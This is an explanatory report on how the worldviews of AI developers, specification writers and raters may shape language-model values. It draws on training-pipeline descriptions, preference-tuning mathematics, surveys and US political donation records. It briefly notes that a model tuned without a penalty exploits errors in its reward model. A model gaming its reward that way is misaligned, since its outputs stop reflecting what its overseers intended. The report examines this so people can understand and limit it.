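# The shared worldviews of AI developers and their influence on model values

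## How people's judgments enter a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these models into assistants. People ask the assistants about many subjects, including some on which people disagree because their values differ, such as abortion, immigration and the existence of God. A model's answers to such questions tend to follow a stable pattern, called *model values*.

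A fairly small number of people deliberately shape a language model. They choose the training text, write down how the model should behave, and hire and instruct raters, who write, score or compare model answers (many papers call them annotators, labelers or crowdworkers). *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) warns that when small groups of developers define the norms, worldviews (political, religious and moral outlooks) that few of those developers hold may be left out.

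The worry is that developers' worldviews may be homogeneous, meaning they vary less than the public's, or unrepresentative, meaning their average is far from the public's. A group can have either property without the other. For example, a company whose staff split evenly between two outlooks that are both rare among the public would be unrepresentative but not homogeneous.

### From web text to assistant

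Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Most companies keep the details secret, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, documents every stage of building one family of models, along with the data. The team pretrained the models on close to six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), much of it from web pages and academic PDFs. The people who wrote that text weren't thinking about training a model, and they far outnumber everyone else involved. Staff still decide how much each writer's text counts. The Olmo team removed duplicates, set the proportions of the different sources and repeated documents that scored well on quality.

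Anthropic does much the same but discloses less. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document published with a model's release, Anthropic lists public web text, public and private datasets, and text from other models, and mentions filtering by automatic classifiers. Website operators also have a small influence, because Anthropic's crawler skips sites that ask not to be crawled.

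This stage produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. The Olmo 3 base model reflects some of its developers' ideas about a good answer as well as the contents of the web. Before post-training, in a step called "midtraining", the developers trained it on a further 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering data, and deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning.

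Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with example answers, which the model learns to imitate. Hired people once wrote most of these, but models now write many of them. A specification, which is a company's written account of how its model should behave, guides the model that writes the examples. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution. According to the credits in *Claude's Constitution*, Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, and three other named people and several Claude models made significant contributions. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that its intention for Claude's ethics is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions".

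Those few people have a lot of influence. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to write training conversations, produce answers in line with it and rank possible answers, all of which can be used to train later models. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog describe training a model first on model-written documents that fit the constitution, then on example answers to difficult questions, and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. The company also asked outside experts for comments on the constitution, but the number of contributors is a poor measure of influence because one person's paragraph can be used to generate thousands of training examples.

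Raters matter most in preference tuning. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the usual version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps. First, raters rank alternative answers. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same answers. Third, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly raters would score any answer. Fourth, the developer tunes the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. Before the first step, staff decide whom to hire as raters, what to ask them, how to check their work and what to do when they disagree.

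Companies have chosen and instructed their raters in very different ways. In 2022 the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the raters' instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and counted it against job applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic's team mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, although it too kept a channel for discussing hard cases. DeepMind asked its raters whether an answer broke particular rules, such as a ban on financial advice.

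Coyne calls the OpenAI arrangement *extension*, because the raters extend the designers' judgments to cases that the designers don't have time to judge. He points out that one should expect the rater pool under this arrangement to lean towards people like the designers. If hiring tests and instructions pull raters towards the staff's opinion, the raters' own backgrounds may affect the model's values less than one would expect from their demographics.

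AI models can also do the rating. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write principles and a model judges which answers fit them better. Coyne interprets this as combining the designers' preferences, which enter through the choice of principles, with the usage of many web authors, which enters through the model's understanding of words like "harmful". Other rewards don't involve opinion. For example, Ettinger and colleagues end their training with reinforcement learning that relies largely on automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

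Before release, staff test the model and decide which results are good enough. For political questions, Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing sides across 150 topics. A Claude model grades the answers, partly on whether both prompts in a pair received answers of comparable depth and quality. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt (instructions the company places before a conversation), compared with 94.9% for its predecessor. The test is public, so outsiders can dispute its definition of fairness, but it could easily miss a blind spot that Anthropic's staff share with the model.

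Staff can still change a model's behavior at this point without training it further. When Anthropic's policy experts noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, the company added a line to the system prompt of its consumer product.

### Difference, resemblance and influence

People arguing about developers' worldviews tend to conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that contributors differ from the public, that models' answers resemble contributors' views, and that contributors' views caused those answers.

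To show that contributors to a language model differ from the public, a researcher has to ask samples of both groups the same questions, or use a substitute for their answers, such as records of political donations. It matters which contributors are sampled, because someone who writes a model's constitution writes instructions about abortion and an engineer who keeps the computing cluster running does not, though the two may vote alike.

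To show that a model resembles its contributors, researchers also need to measure the model's answers, preferably over many wordings and repeated runs, and compare them with the contributors' own answers. Without that comparison, a finding that a model is to the left of the average voter does not show that its answers match those of its developers.

Influence is the hardest to establish. The best evidence comes from an experiment that changes who contributes and holds everything else fixed. Ali and colleagues did this by tuning the same models on different groups' ratings, and the resulting models behaved differently. Weaker but still useful evidence comes from a documented company decision followed closely by a change in the model, or from a comparison of one model before and after a given stage of training. Even a perfect experiment on raters would not show what the engineers or the people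 who wrote the specification contributed.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A company whose staff held very unusual views could still ship a model close to the public's center because the staff worked hard at it, which would be difference without resemblance. Staff who knew their own leanings might overcorrect and push a model the other way, which would be influence without resemblance. A model might also match its developers closely because both had learned from the same newspapers and textbooks, which would be resemblance without influence.

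That last possibility is one of several rival explanations for a resemblance. The people who write most online are not a random sample of humanity, and if their views happen to be close to those of software engineers, pretraining alone could produce the resemblance. Researchers can test this by measuring the base model's views, though the earlier caution about midtraining applies.

Accuracy may also explain why a model's answers are closer to one political camp's views. Askell and Carlsmith ask for factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics as well as balance. If one camp rejects a well-supported finding more often than the other, a model that reports the finding will be closer to the camp that rejects it less often, whatever its developers believe. Questions with no factual answer are therefore a better test of values.

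Commercial and legal caution might also lead a company to train its model to avoid statements that many of its staff would make in private. Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic's more specific guidelines may reflect "commercial viability, legal constraints, or reputational factors". They also want Claude, by default, to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. Commercial caution would probably produce refusals and careful balance more often than a consistent lean, but it could produce a lean if a company feared one kind of scandal more than another. Law has a similar effect. Askell and Carlsmith mention defamation, privacy and requests that are legal in one country but illegal in another.

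The rival explanations for a model's leanings are not fully independent of developers' worldviews. Somebody decided which web pages counted as high quality, which sources settle a factual dispute and which scandal would be worst. A leaning that an analyst attributes to "the data" may still come from a human choice made at an earlier stage.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Raters' influence is the easiest to follow in detail, because the mathematics of preference tuning is simple. Take one question and two answers, A and B. A reward model assigns each answer a number, r(A) and r(B). Developers usually link these numbers to raters' choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

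probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When r(A) and r(B) are equal, the formula gives a probability of one half that a rater chooses A, and the probability approaches one as r(A) rises further above r(B). Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. If 70% of raters chose A, the best fit is the gap that gives a probability of 0.7, which is r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

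The formula does not account for who the rater is. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the underlying assumption that every answer has a hidden reward and that observed choices vary randomly around it. Suppose that seven people in ten always choose A and the other three always choose B, or that everyone wavers and picks A seven times in ten. The fitted gap between the rewards for A and B is 0.85 in both cases, so the reward model represents a lasting disagreement between two groups the same way it represents indecision.

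Next, the developer tunes the language model to earn a high reward while paying a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and is zero when they match. The penalty exists because reward models make mistakes, and a language model free to chase reward without limit will find and exploit them. Call the penalty strength b. The best trade-off has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives in one line: the tuned model's probability for an answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/b). For two answers this becomes

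new odds of A = old odds of A × exp(gap/b)

A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that DPO treats b times the logarithm of (new probability/old probability) as the reward for an answer. Putting that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and solving for the odds gives the equation above, so with ample data and exact optimization both methods produce the same model.

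### A worked example

Suppose answers A and B start out equally likely, so the old odds are 1, and 70% of raters prefer A. With b = 1, the new odds are exp(0.85), or about 2.33, and the model gives A 70% of the time, matching the split among its raters. With b = 0.1, the exponent is ten times as large, the odds rise to nearly 4,800 to 1, and the model gives A 99.98% of the time. A user would then see B about once in 5,000 answers, even though 30% of raters preferred it.

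Different rater pools give these results:

| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, b = 1 | Model gives A, b = 0.5 | Model gives A, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% | 99.98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| 51% | 51% | 52.0% | 59.9% |
| 45% | 45% | 40.1% | 11.85% |

Suppose a company with b = 0.1 recruits people to make its pool less one-sided, changing the split from 70/30 to 60/40. The model's answers move by less than two percentage points. If the company keeps recruiting until the split is 45/55, they move by a further 86 points. With strong tuning, a more mixed pool matters most on questions where it changes which side has the majority. Where the majority stays the same, the minority can grow considerably with little effect on the answers.

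By the same arithmetic, one-sided output from a finished model is only weak evidence that its raters were one-sided. If an answer comes up 98% of the time, the raters may have been nearly unanimous, with penalized tuning slightly amplifying their preference, but a 60/40 split that was amplified much more would fit just as well.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a question on which 51% of raters prefer one answer. With no penalty, a model that maximizes only reward gives that answer every time. The researchers call it *preference collapse* when a model almost entirely disregards the minority's preference.

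Of the assumptions made here, the equal start is probably the least realistic. Xiao and colleagues show that a tuned model matches its raters only when b is 1 and the starting model favors neither answer. They then sampled pairs of answers from two small models and found that the starting probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, perhaps because longer answers are automatically less probable. If pretraining and example answers have left A with a 10% chance, and 70% of raters prefer it, tuning at b = 1 raises it only to 20.6%, so the starting model outweighs a clear majority of raters. At b = 0.1, A reaches 99.8%. How much raters' preferences count relative to web text therefore depends partly on b, which engineers choose for technical reasons.

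The example also allows only two answers. A real model can phrase a reply in many ways, and if enough raters on both sides like a balanced reply best, strong tuning will lead the model to give that reply. The example also assumes that the reward model has the gap exactly right and that every rater's choice goes into the fit. A real reward model has to estimate the gap for most questions from comparisons on other questions. Some developers take a majority vote first, so a 70/30 split and a 51/49 split are both recorded as a win for A, and the size of the minority is lost before tuning starts. Ali and colleagues found that this choice also changes the tuned model.

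Finally, the formula describes where tuning would end if it ran to completion, but developers stop earlier. Published settings suggest that b = 0.1 is not extreme. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that retrained the small open model OLMo 2, used a penalty of 0.01 in reinforcement learning and gave ten points for a correct answer. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing b by ten. The study's DPO setting, 5, is not comparable, because that version of DPO averages over the length of the answer. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, but for only 20 updates. Both reinforcement-learning runs used tasks that a program can check, where near-certainty is desirable. They show which settings engineers are used to, but they are little evidence of how far any company's tuning on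 contested questions goes. Stopping early reduces the amplification, though Xiao and colleagues note that it cannot remove a bias in the target.

They also tried a training objective that rewards variety in the answers, so that a model that fully optimizes it reproduces the raters' split. The basic form of this objective made one of their two models produce text that did not read as natural language. A restricted form, which applies the objective only to answers to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability, avoided this problem and reduced the mismatch between the tuned model and the reward model by 29% for one model and 41% for the other.

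## What surveys and donation records show about AI developers

Tuning can only pass on preferences that somebody holds, so it matters whether the people who build language models have unusual preferences. The surveys that come closest to sampling staff at the leading AI companies covered broader groups: people who work with AI, people who publish AI research, and people who study AI safety. Donation records identify company staff more directly, because US political filings name each donor's employer, but they cover only the staff who gave money.

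### Political leanings

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, gave the same questionnaire to three US groups: 175 AI practitioners, 755 crowdworkers and a census-matched sample of 743 people. Among the practitioners, 52% described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the census-matched sample.

A gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance. After the team dropped people who failed more than one attention check, 140 practitioners remained, and a random sample of 140 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Recruitment is a bigger problem. Of the original 175, 156 answered an open call on Twitter and 19 came through internal mailing lists at one large technology company. People who volunteer for a survey about AI ethics may well be more liberal than colleagues who don't. The data also predate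 ChatGPT, and the industry has hired many people since.

In the same questionnaire, respondents picked the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. Safety was the public's most common choice, at 76%. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. Across the groups, liberal-leaning respondents were 10% more likely than conservatives to choose fairness. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that political leaning explains about 27% of the difference between practitioners and the public on fairness.

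Practitioners also rated most of the values as less important than the public did when the questions described a particular system, such as one that predicts who will repay a loan. Women and Black respondents gave higher ratings than others, and the practitioner sample had a smaller share of both (40% women and 2.2% Black respondents, against 52% and 15% in the census-matched sample). This demographic difference explains only about 15% of the gap between practitioners' and the public's ratings. Working in AI may change how people see these questions, or recruiting on Twitter may have attracted people who were unusual in ways the survey did not measure. Either way, a company that hired for demographic balance could not assume that its staff's priorities would match the public's.

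The political imbalance looks larger among alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 of them for the company AE Studio. About 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, while four people, or roughly 3%, called themselves conservative. Allowing for sampling error, the true share of conservatives could be as high as about 8%.

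Selection bias is again a bigger concern than sampling error. Berg and colleagues recruited almost everyone by posting on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, so their results may reflect the forum's politics as much as the field's. Still, the respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organization. These respondents are closer to the people who shape model behavior than a random software engineer would be.

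Party labels may not capture what sets this group apart. Berg and colleagues also used a questionnaire to measure three moral concerns. Respondents scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, while their scores on liberty ranged widely around the middle. Many wrote in their own unusual political labels. Members of such a group could disagree about how much the state should regulate, even if hardly any of them would defend a custom because it is old.

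### Attitudes to institutions and to AI

Trust in institutions also reveals political outlook. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports an autumn 2019 survey of researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 contacted, 524 replied. Respondents rated how much they would trust various organizations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest. They put more trust in international bodies such as the United Nations and the European Union than the US public did in a 2018 survey. They put relatively little trust in the armed forces of the countries where they worked, while Americans rated the US military among the most trustworthy organizations.

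The US public also considered managing the risks of US–China competition over AI much more important than researchers did, rating its importance at an average of 2.52 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.77 among researchers. About 58% of researchers strongly opposed their peers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organization did so.

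Nationality probably explains part of these differences. Many machine learning researchers neither come from the United States nor work there, so they are unlikely to share Americans' regard for the US military. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that their wording lowered the score for China, since a researcher could take the risk seriously but doubt that companies and governments would manage it well. Even so, the differences are among the largest in any of the surveys, and they concern war and national loyalty, on which a model can easily take a side.

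On most other subjects, the two groups were much closer. Both put data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of self-driving cars among their top five concerns. Researchers seem to differ from the other group more in their views of armies and international bodies than in what worries them.

The largest of these surveys, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. In the summer of 2024, the team at University College London invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take part. About 7.6% started the questionnaire, 5.3% finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses. To compare these researchers with the public, the team reused questions from 2023 surveys of the British public. The researchers came from all over the world, but a check on those working in the UK found no substantial differences on the main issues.

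Researchers were much more hopeful about AI than the British public. Only 9% of researchers thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. More of the public gave no clear answer, but excluding those people widens the gap to about 9% against 33%. Fewer than 1% of researchers, compared with 36% of the public, thought that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked about harms, however, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

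AI researchers and the British public hold similar views on whether AI companies should need explicit permission to train on someone's text or images. Among people with an opinion, about 49% of both the public and academic researchers said they should, as did about 45% of researchers in industry. Researchers look more protective of creators in the raw figures (47% of academics and 43% of those in industry, against 37% of the public) because a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Experts are more likely to have a view on their own subject, so comparing raw figures can make a difference in familiarity look like a difference in values.

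*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center study, found that experts in the United States were also more optimistic than the public. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, both the 1,013 experts and the public wanted more regulation.

Optimism about AI is a poor predictor of whether someone is on the left or the right. Pew reported in November 2025 that Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI in daily life, though they differed on regulating it. AI may therefore be one of the better subjects for detecting developers' influence on models, because developers differ clearly from the public on it and the difference does not follow the usual party lines. However, a hopeful model would not prove that influence, since a company that sells AI also has a commercial reason to want its model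 to sound hopeful.

Researchers' opinions about the public are more relevant to how companies choose contributors. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the longer report on the London survey, notes that researchers tended to attribute public attitudes to a lack of knowledge. They wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning in decisions about how people use AI more than in decisions about what to build. They also wanted AI to reflect human values but paid little attention to social science research. People with these opinions could sincerely want a model that serves everyone and still see little need to ask many outsiders how it should behave.

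### Education, nationality and religion

AI researchers differ from the public more in education than in politics. In the London survey, 71% had a doctorate and 22% had another graduate degree. Men made up 81% of the respondents, compared with 91% in the survey by Zhang and colleagues and 84% in the one by Berg and colleagues, whose respondents were mostly under 30.

AI researchers are more varied in nationality than any one country's public, but they can still look narrow compared with the world's population. O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked in 92 countries, with 25% in the United States, 11% in the UK and 8% in China. Only 17% worked in low- and middle-income countries, where most of the world's people live. The team sent its questionnaire only in English, to people who had published in English.

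These surveys contain much less on religion. Jakesch and colleagues asked about gender, age, ethnicity, politics, occupation and education, but not religion, and O'Donovan and colleagues give no figures for it. The nearest measure is the low traditionalism score among alignment researchers, which is a poor substitute because religious belief and attachment to tradition do not always go together. Inferring belief from education would also be unsafe. A workforce that recruits heavily from several continents may include many observant Hindus, Muslims and Christians, contrary to a stereotype of Silicon Valley. These data therefore cannot establish whether a model that favors one religion or none resembles its developers in that respect.

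### Reading political donations

US campaigns must report a donor's name and employer to the Federal Election Commission once the donor's gifts reach $200. Individuals can give a candidate up to $3,500 each for the primary and the general election. They can give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that spend on elections without coordinating with a candidate.

Donation records have long placed technology workers on the left. *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, by Pardes and Burke in *The Information*, found that 15% of political donations by employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta in one midterm cycle went to Republican candidates or committees, a larger share than in the previous two cycles.

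A donor list can exaggerate a political lean among staff, because people on one side may be more willing to donate. Republicans who expect disapproval at work, for example, have an extra reason not to appear in a public database. If staff who lean Democratic were three times as likely to donate as staff who lean Republican, a 9-to-1 Democratic majority among donors would imply a 3-to-1 majority among all staff. Republicans would then make up 25% of the workforce, rather than the 10% suggested by the donor list.

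The fullest figures on donations by AI companies' staff come from *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, an article in Transformer, a publication about AI. By the end of March 2026, people who listed Anthropic as their employer had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, or over $12,500 per donor. That is about 70 donors, from a company with thousands of employees. The median donor gave $6,500 directly to campaigns. Three people together gave about $285,000, almost a third of the total. OpenAI's staff made 162 donations worth just over $300,000, and many of the largest donors seemed to work on AI safety.

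Transformer also keeps a running list of gifts to groups and candidates in races where AI is an issue. By the autumn, it showed $5.29 million from Anthropic employees:

| Recipient | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, which backs supporters of AI safeguards in both parties | 6 | $3.15 million |
| Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Alex Bores | 6 | $790,000 |
| AnthroPAC, the company's employee-funded committee | 384 | $360,074 |
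| Alex Bores, candidate for Congress in New York | 80 | $263,000 |
| Scott Wiener, candidate for Congress in San Francisco | 69 | $202,199 |
| Manny Rutinel, candidate for Congress in Colorado | 68 | $191,863 |
| Public First's Democratic and Republican super PACs | 3 | $205,000 |
| Four other candidates | 38 | $123,100 |

All seven candidates are Democrats, which fits with the surveys. But six wealthy employees supplied about $4.1 million of the $5.29 million, or 78%, so the total mostly reflects their priorities. The number of donors is a better guide to staff opinion than the amount donated, but donors are easy to miscount because the list enters one of them twice, once with his surname first.

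The party of the recipients is also less informative than it looks, because Transformer chose the races for their connection to AI. Bores and Wiener each wrote a state law on AI safety. Bores was running in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where only Democrats had a serious chance, so his donors were choosing among Democrats. Fortune (2026) reported that one of his opponents told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". An Anthropic engineer who gave him $7,000 probably did so to support AI regulation. She may also hold liberal views on abortion or immigration, but the gift is weak evidence of that.

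Some donations support both Democrats and Republicans. Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's Alignment Science team until May 2026, gave $100,000 to each of Public First's two super PACs, one Democratic and one Republican. AnthroPAC, which received more separate contributions from staff than all the listed candidates combined, is also designed to support both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that staff contributions to the PAC are voluntary and limited to $5,000 per person a year. These contributions may reflect loyalty to the company more than political outlook.

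The donors also did not decide independently. Transformer links the giving to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to put money and effort where they will do the most good, and which has drawn many of its members into AI work. In several public discussions on LessWrong, people urged readers to support particular candidates, including Bores and Wiener. Eighty contributions to one campaign may therefore reflect a few persuasive posts. They are good evidence that the donors share a social world, in which people read the same forum and trust the same advice, but weaker evidence that eighty people separately reached the same conclusion.

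Transformer discloses that it has a connection to that world too. Its main donor is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, some of whose employees gave to the same candidates. Anyone can check Transformer's sums against the public filings, though the filings contain mistakes. They listed one person as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of gifts after that person had left for Anthropic in 2024. Transformer's list for Google totals $274,451, including $18,500 for the Republican senator Pete Ricketts. It omits a $250,000 gift to Public First from an engineer at Google DeepMind, perhaps because the filing named DeepMind rather than Google as her employer.

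Some reported donation totals are far larger, but they usually count different people. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* (2025) included board members and investors, and its total is almost 200 times what Transformer found employees had given directly. Investors do not write training data, though their politics may influence a company's strategy.

### Executives and their employees

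Donation records are more useful for comparing people inside a company, because everyone faces the same reporting rules and, in 2026, many employees gave in the same races. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and part of the staff took opposite sides. Pho and Waldron (2026) analyzed filings up to June 2026 in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They reported that Brockman and his wife gave a combined $50 million to two super PAC networks, MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future. MAGA Inc. supports Donald Trump. Leading the Future supports candidates friendly to the AI industry in both parties, and it spent $6 million against Bores through an affiliated committee.

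Sixteen OpenAI employees gave $86,000 directly to Bores. Two employees gave $205,000 to a group that supported him, and one gave $200,000 to Dream NYC. Some of these donors may be the same people, so at most 19 employees gave a total of just under $500,000, about a hundredth of what the Brockmans gave. Mission Local found no employee whose giving matched Brockman's. Seventeen employees also gave $93,000 to Wiener. OpenAI's leadership had opposed his earlier bill to regulate AI companies.

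Political donations from people at OpenAI leaned heavily towards Trump and against AI regulation when measured in dollars, but nearly the opposite way when measured by number of donors. Neither measure covers the large majority of employees, who gave nothing. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that the donors are "a subset of workers that have strong political opinions", with the money to act on them and presumably secure jobs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave much less than Brockman. His $7,000 went to Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who had introduced a bill on AI security.

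By October 2026, Brockman had told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The disagreement was visible within the company, but it would be a stretch to conclude that his employees changed his mind about regulation.

Anthropic's leaders and staff mostly gave to the same side. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First in May 2026, and five employees gave it a total of $2.2 million. The company gave $40 million to an affiliated group, Public First Action. Amodei has also supported Democrats. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* reports that he gave $5,000 to Joe Biden's campaign in 2020, when he still worked at OpenAI.

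The main exception is Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's co-founders. In October 2026, the journalist Alex Shultz reported in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* that Brown had begun supporting Republicans and had given $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. A week later, in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, Shultz reported that Brown had also given $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Shultz found that donation in a state database, because federal filings don't cover races for state office.

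Brown's gifts are large enough to distort a count by dollars. His $250,000 gift to the Senate Leadership Fund alone equals about a third of what Anthropic's staff gave directly to the seven Democrats in Transformer's list, which omits the gift because the fund is not an AI-related group. It is less clear whether the gifts reflect Brown's own views. Shultz notes that his few earlier donations did not go to Republicans, and that the change came as Anthropic was trying to improve relations with the Trump administration. Brown may be a conservative who has become more open about it, or he may be lobbying. The same doubt applies to colleagues who gave to Democrats because of an AI bill.

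Executives can order changes in how a model behaves and hire or remove the people who write its specification, but lower-ranking staff do most of the daily work. If the two groups disagree about a model's values, the outcome probably depends on how closely executives follow the details. The divided donations at OpenAI are a reason not to predict the politics of its models from those of its president.

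### Distance from the public and variety within the group

Most of the differences so far concern averages. They leave open whether developers are also more alike than the public, and in one case where both can be measured, the answers diverge. Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, compared them with the public, and sorted everyone into five types by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. O’Donovan and colleagues report the results:

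| View of AI | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Skeptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Scientists were nearly five times as likely as the public to be positive and less than half as likely to be skeptical. Two scientists picked at random would belong to different types 70% of the time, compared with 68% for two members of the public. By this measure, scientists disagree with one another about AI as much as other people do, though their views are more positive overall. Response rates were low (about 8% for the scientists), and five types are a coarse measure, so the difference between 70% and 68% should not be given any weight. The similarity is still hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists in the field all think alike.

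AI practitioners look more politically varied than the public in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, which is an even odder result. If one divides people only into liberal-leaning and everyone else, two randomly chosen practitioners would fall on different sides about 50% of the time, and two members of the public 38% of the time, because the practitioners split almost evenly. But "everyone else" combines moderates, conservatives and people with no firm view, and the practitioners outside the liberal group may have been mostly moderates. Determining which group is more varied would require the full distribution from left to right for both.

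Nearly half of the alignment researchers who answered Berg and colleagues' survey were not progressive, but almost none were conservative. A meeting of ten such researchers would probably include several who disagreed about economics. The chance that it included even one conservative would be less than one in three, and in a lively argument the participants could easily overlook the absence of conservatives.

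Such an absence would matter because, as Jakesch and colleagues describe, people in homogeneous groups tend to assume that everyone else shares their group's opinion. Someone who has never worked with a conservative may not notice that a supposedly neutral answer about gun ownership contains an assumption many gun owners reject. The alignment researchers misjudged even their own colleagues' views. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human abilities across all kinds of tasks, within five years, but they thought that the field as a whole did.

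The people in these samples may be very different from those who decide how a model behaves. About 77% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked in universities or research organizations. Their answers to several questions differed little from those of company researchers, which slightly eases this concern, although people in companies agreed more often that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between respondents in academia and industry on which parts of research to share. Neither comparison covers party politics or religion.

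Alignment researchers may be a better guide than AI researchers in general to the views of the staff who write specifications, and they have distinctive concerns. Only 3.4% of the AI researchers in the London survey named existential risk, the danger that AI causes an irreversible catastrophe, as their greatest worry. Roughly two thirds of the alignment researchers surveyed by Berg and colleagues supported pausing or slowing AI development. The questions differed, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but someone who used AI researchers in general as a stand-in for the people who write a safety-minded company's specification could be badly wrong about what those people fear.

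Donation records occasionally include the few people who write a model's specification. Transformer's list shows that Joe Carlsmith, who wrote significant parts of Claude's constitution, gave $7,000 to Rutinel, the Colorado Democrat. Transformer chose that race because of AI, and the donation does not show how he would want a model to discuss abortion or the existence of God. Larger surveys of the industry would not help much, because a handful of authors can differ from their colleagues in any direction. To settle the question, a company could ask the people who write and apply its specification to answer a standard public opinion survey, and publish the results beside the model's answers.

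## Who rates model answers

Companies have published more about their raters than about the staff who instruct them, though the detailed figures are several years old. Three papers from 2022 describe the people whose judgments trained early assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for the raters of OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) does the same for Anthropic's assistant, and *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) for DeepMind's Sparrow.

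| | OpenAI | Anthropic, general workers | Anthropic, select workers | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 19 of about 40 | 115 | 28 | Percentages only |
| Origin | 10 nationalities | United States | United States | UK residents |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% | 48% |
| Women | 44% | 52% | 46% | 54% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% | 81% |
| University degree | 89% | 64% | 71% | 100% |

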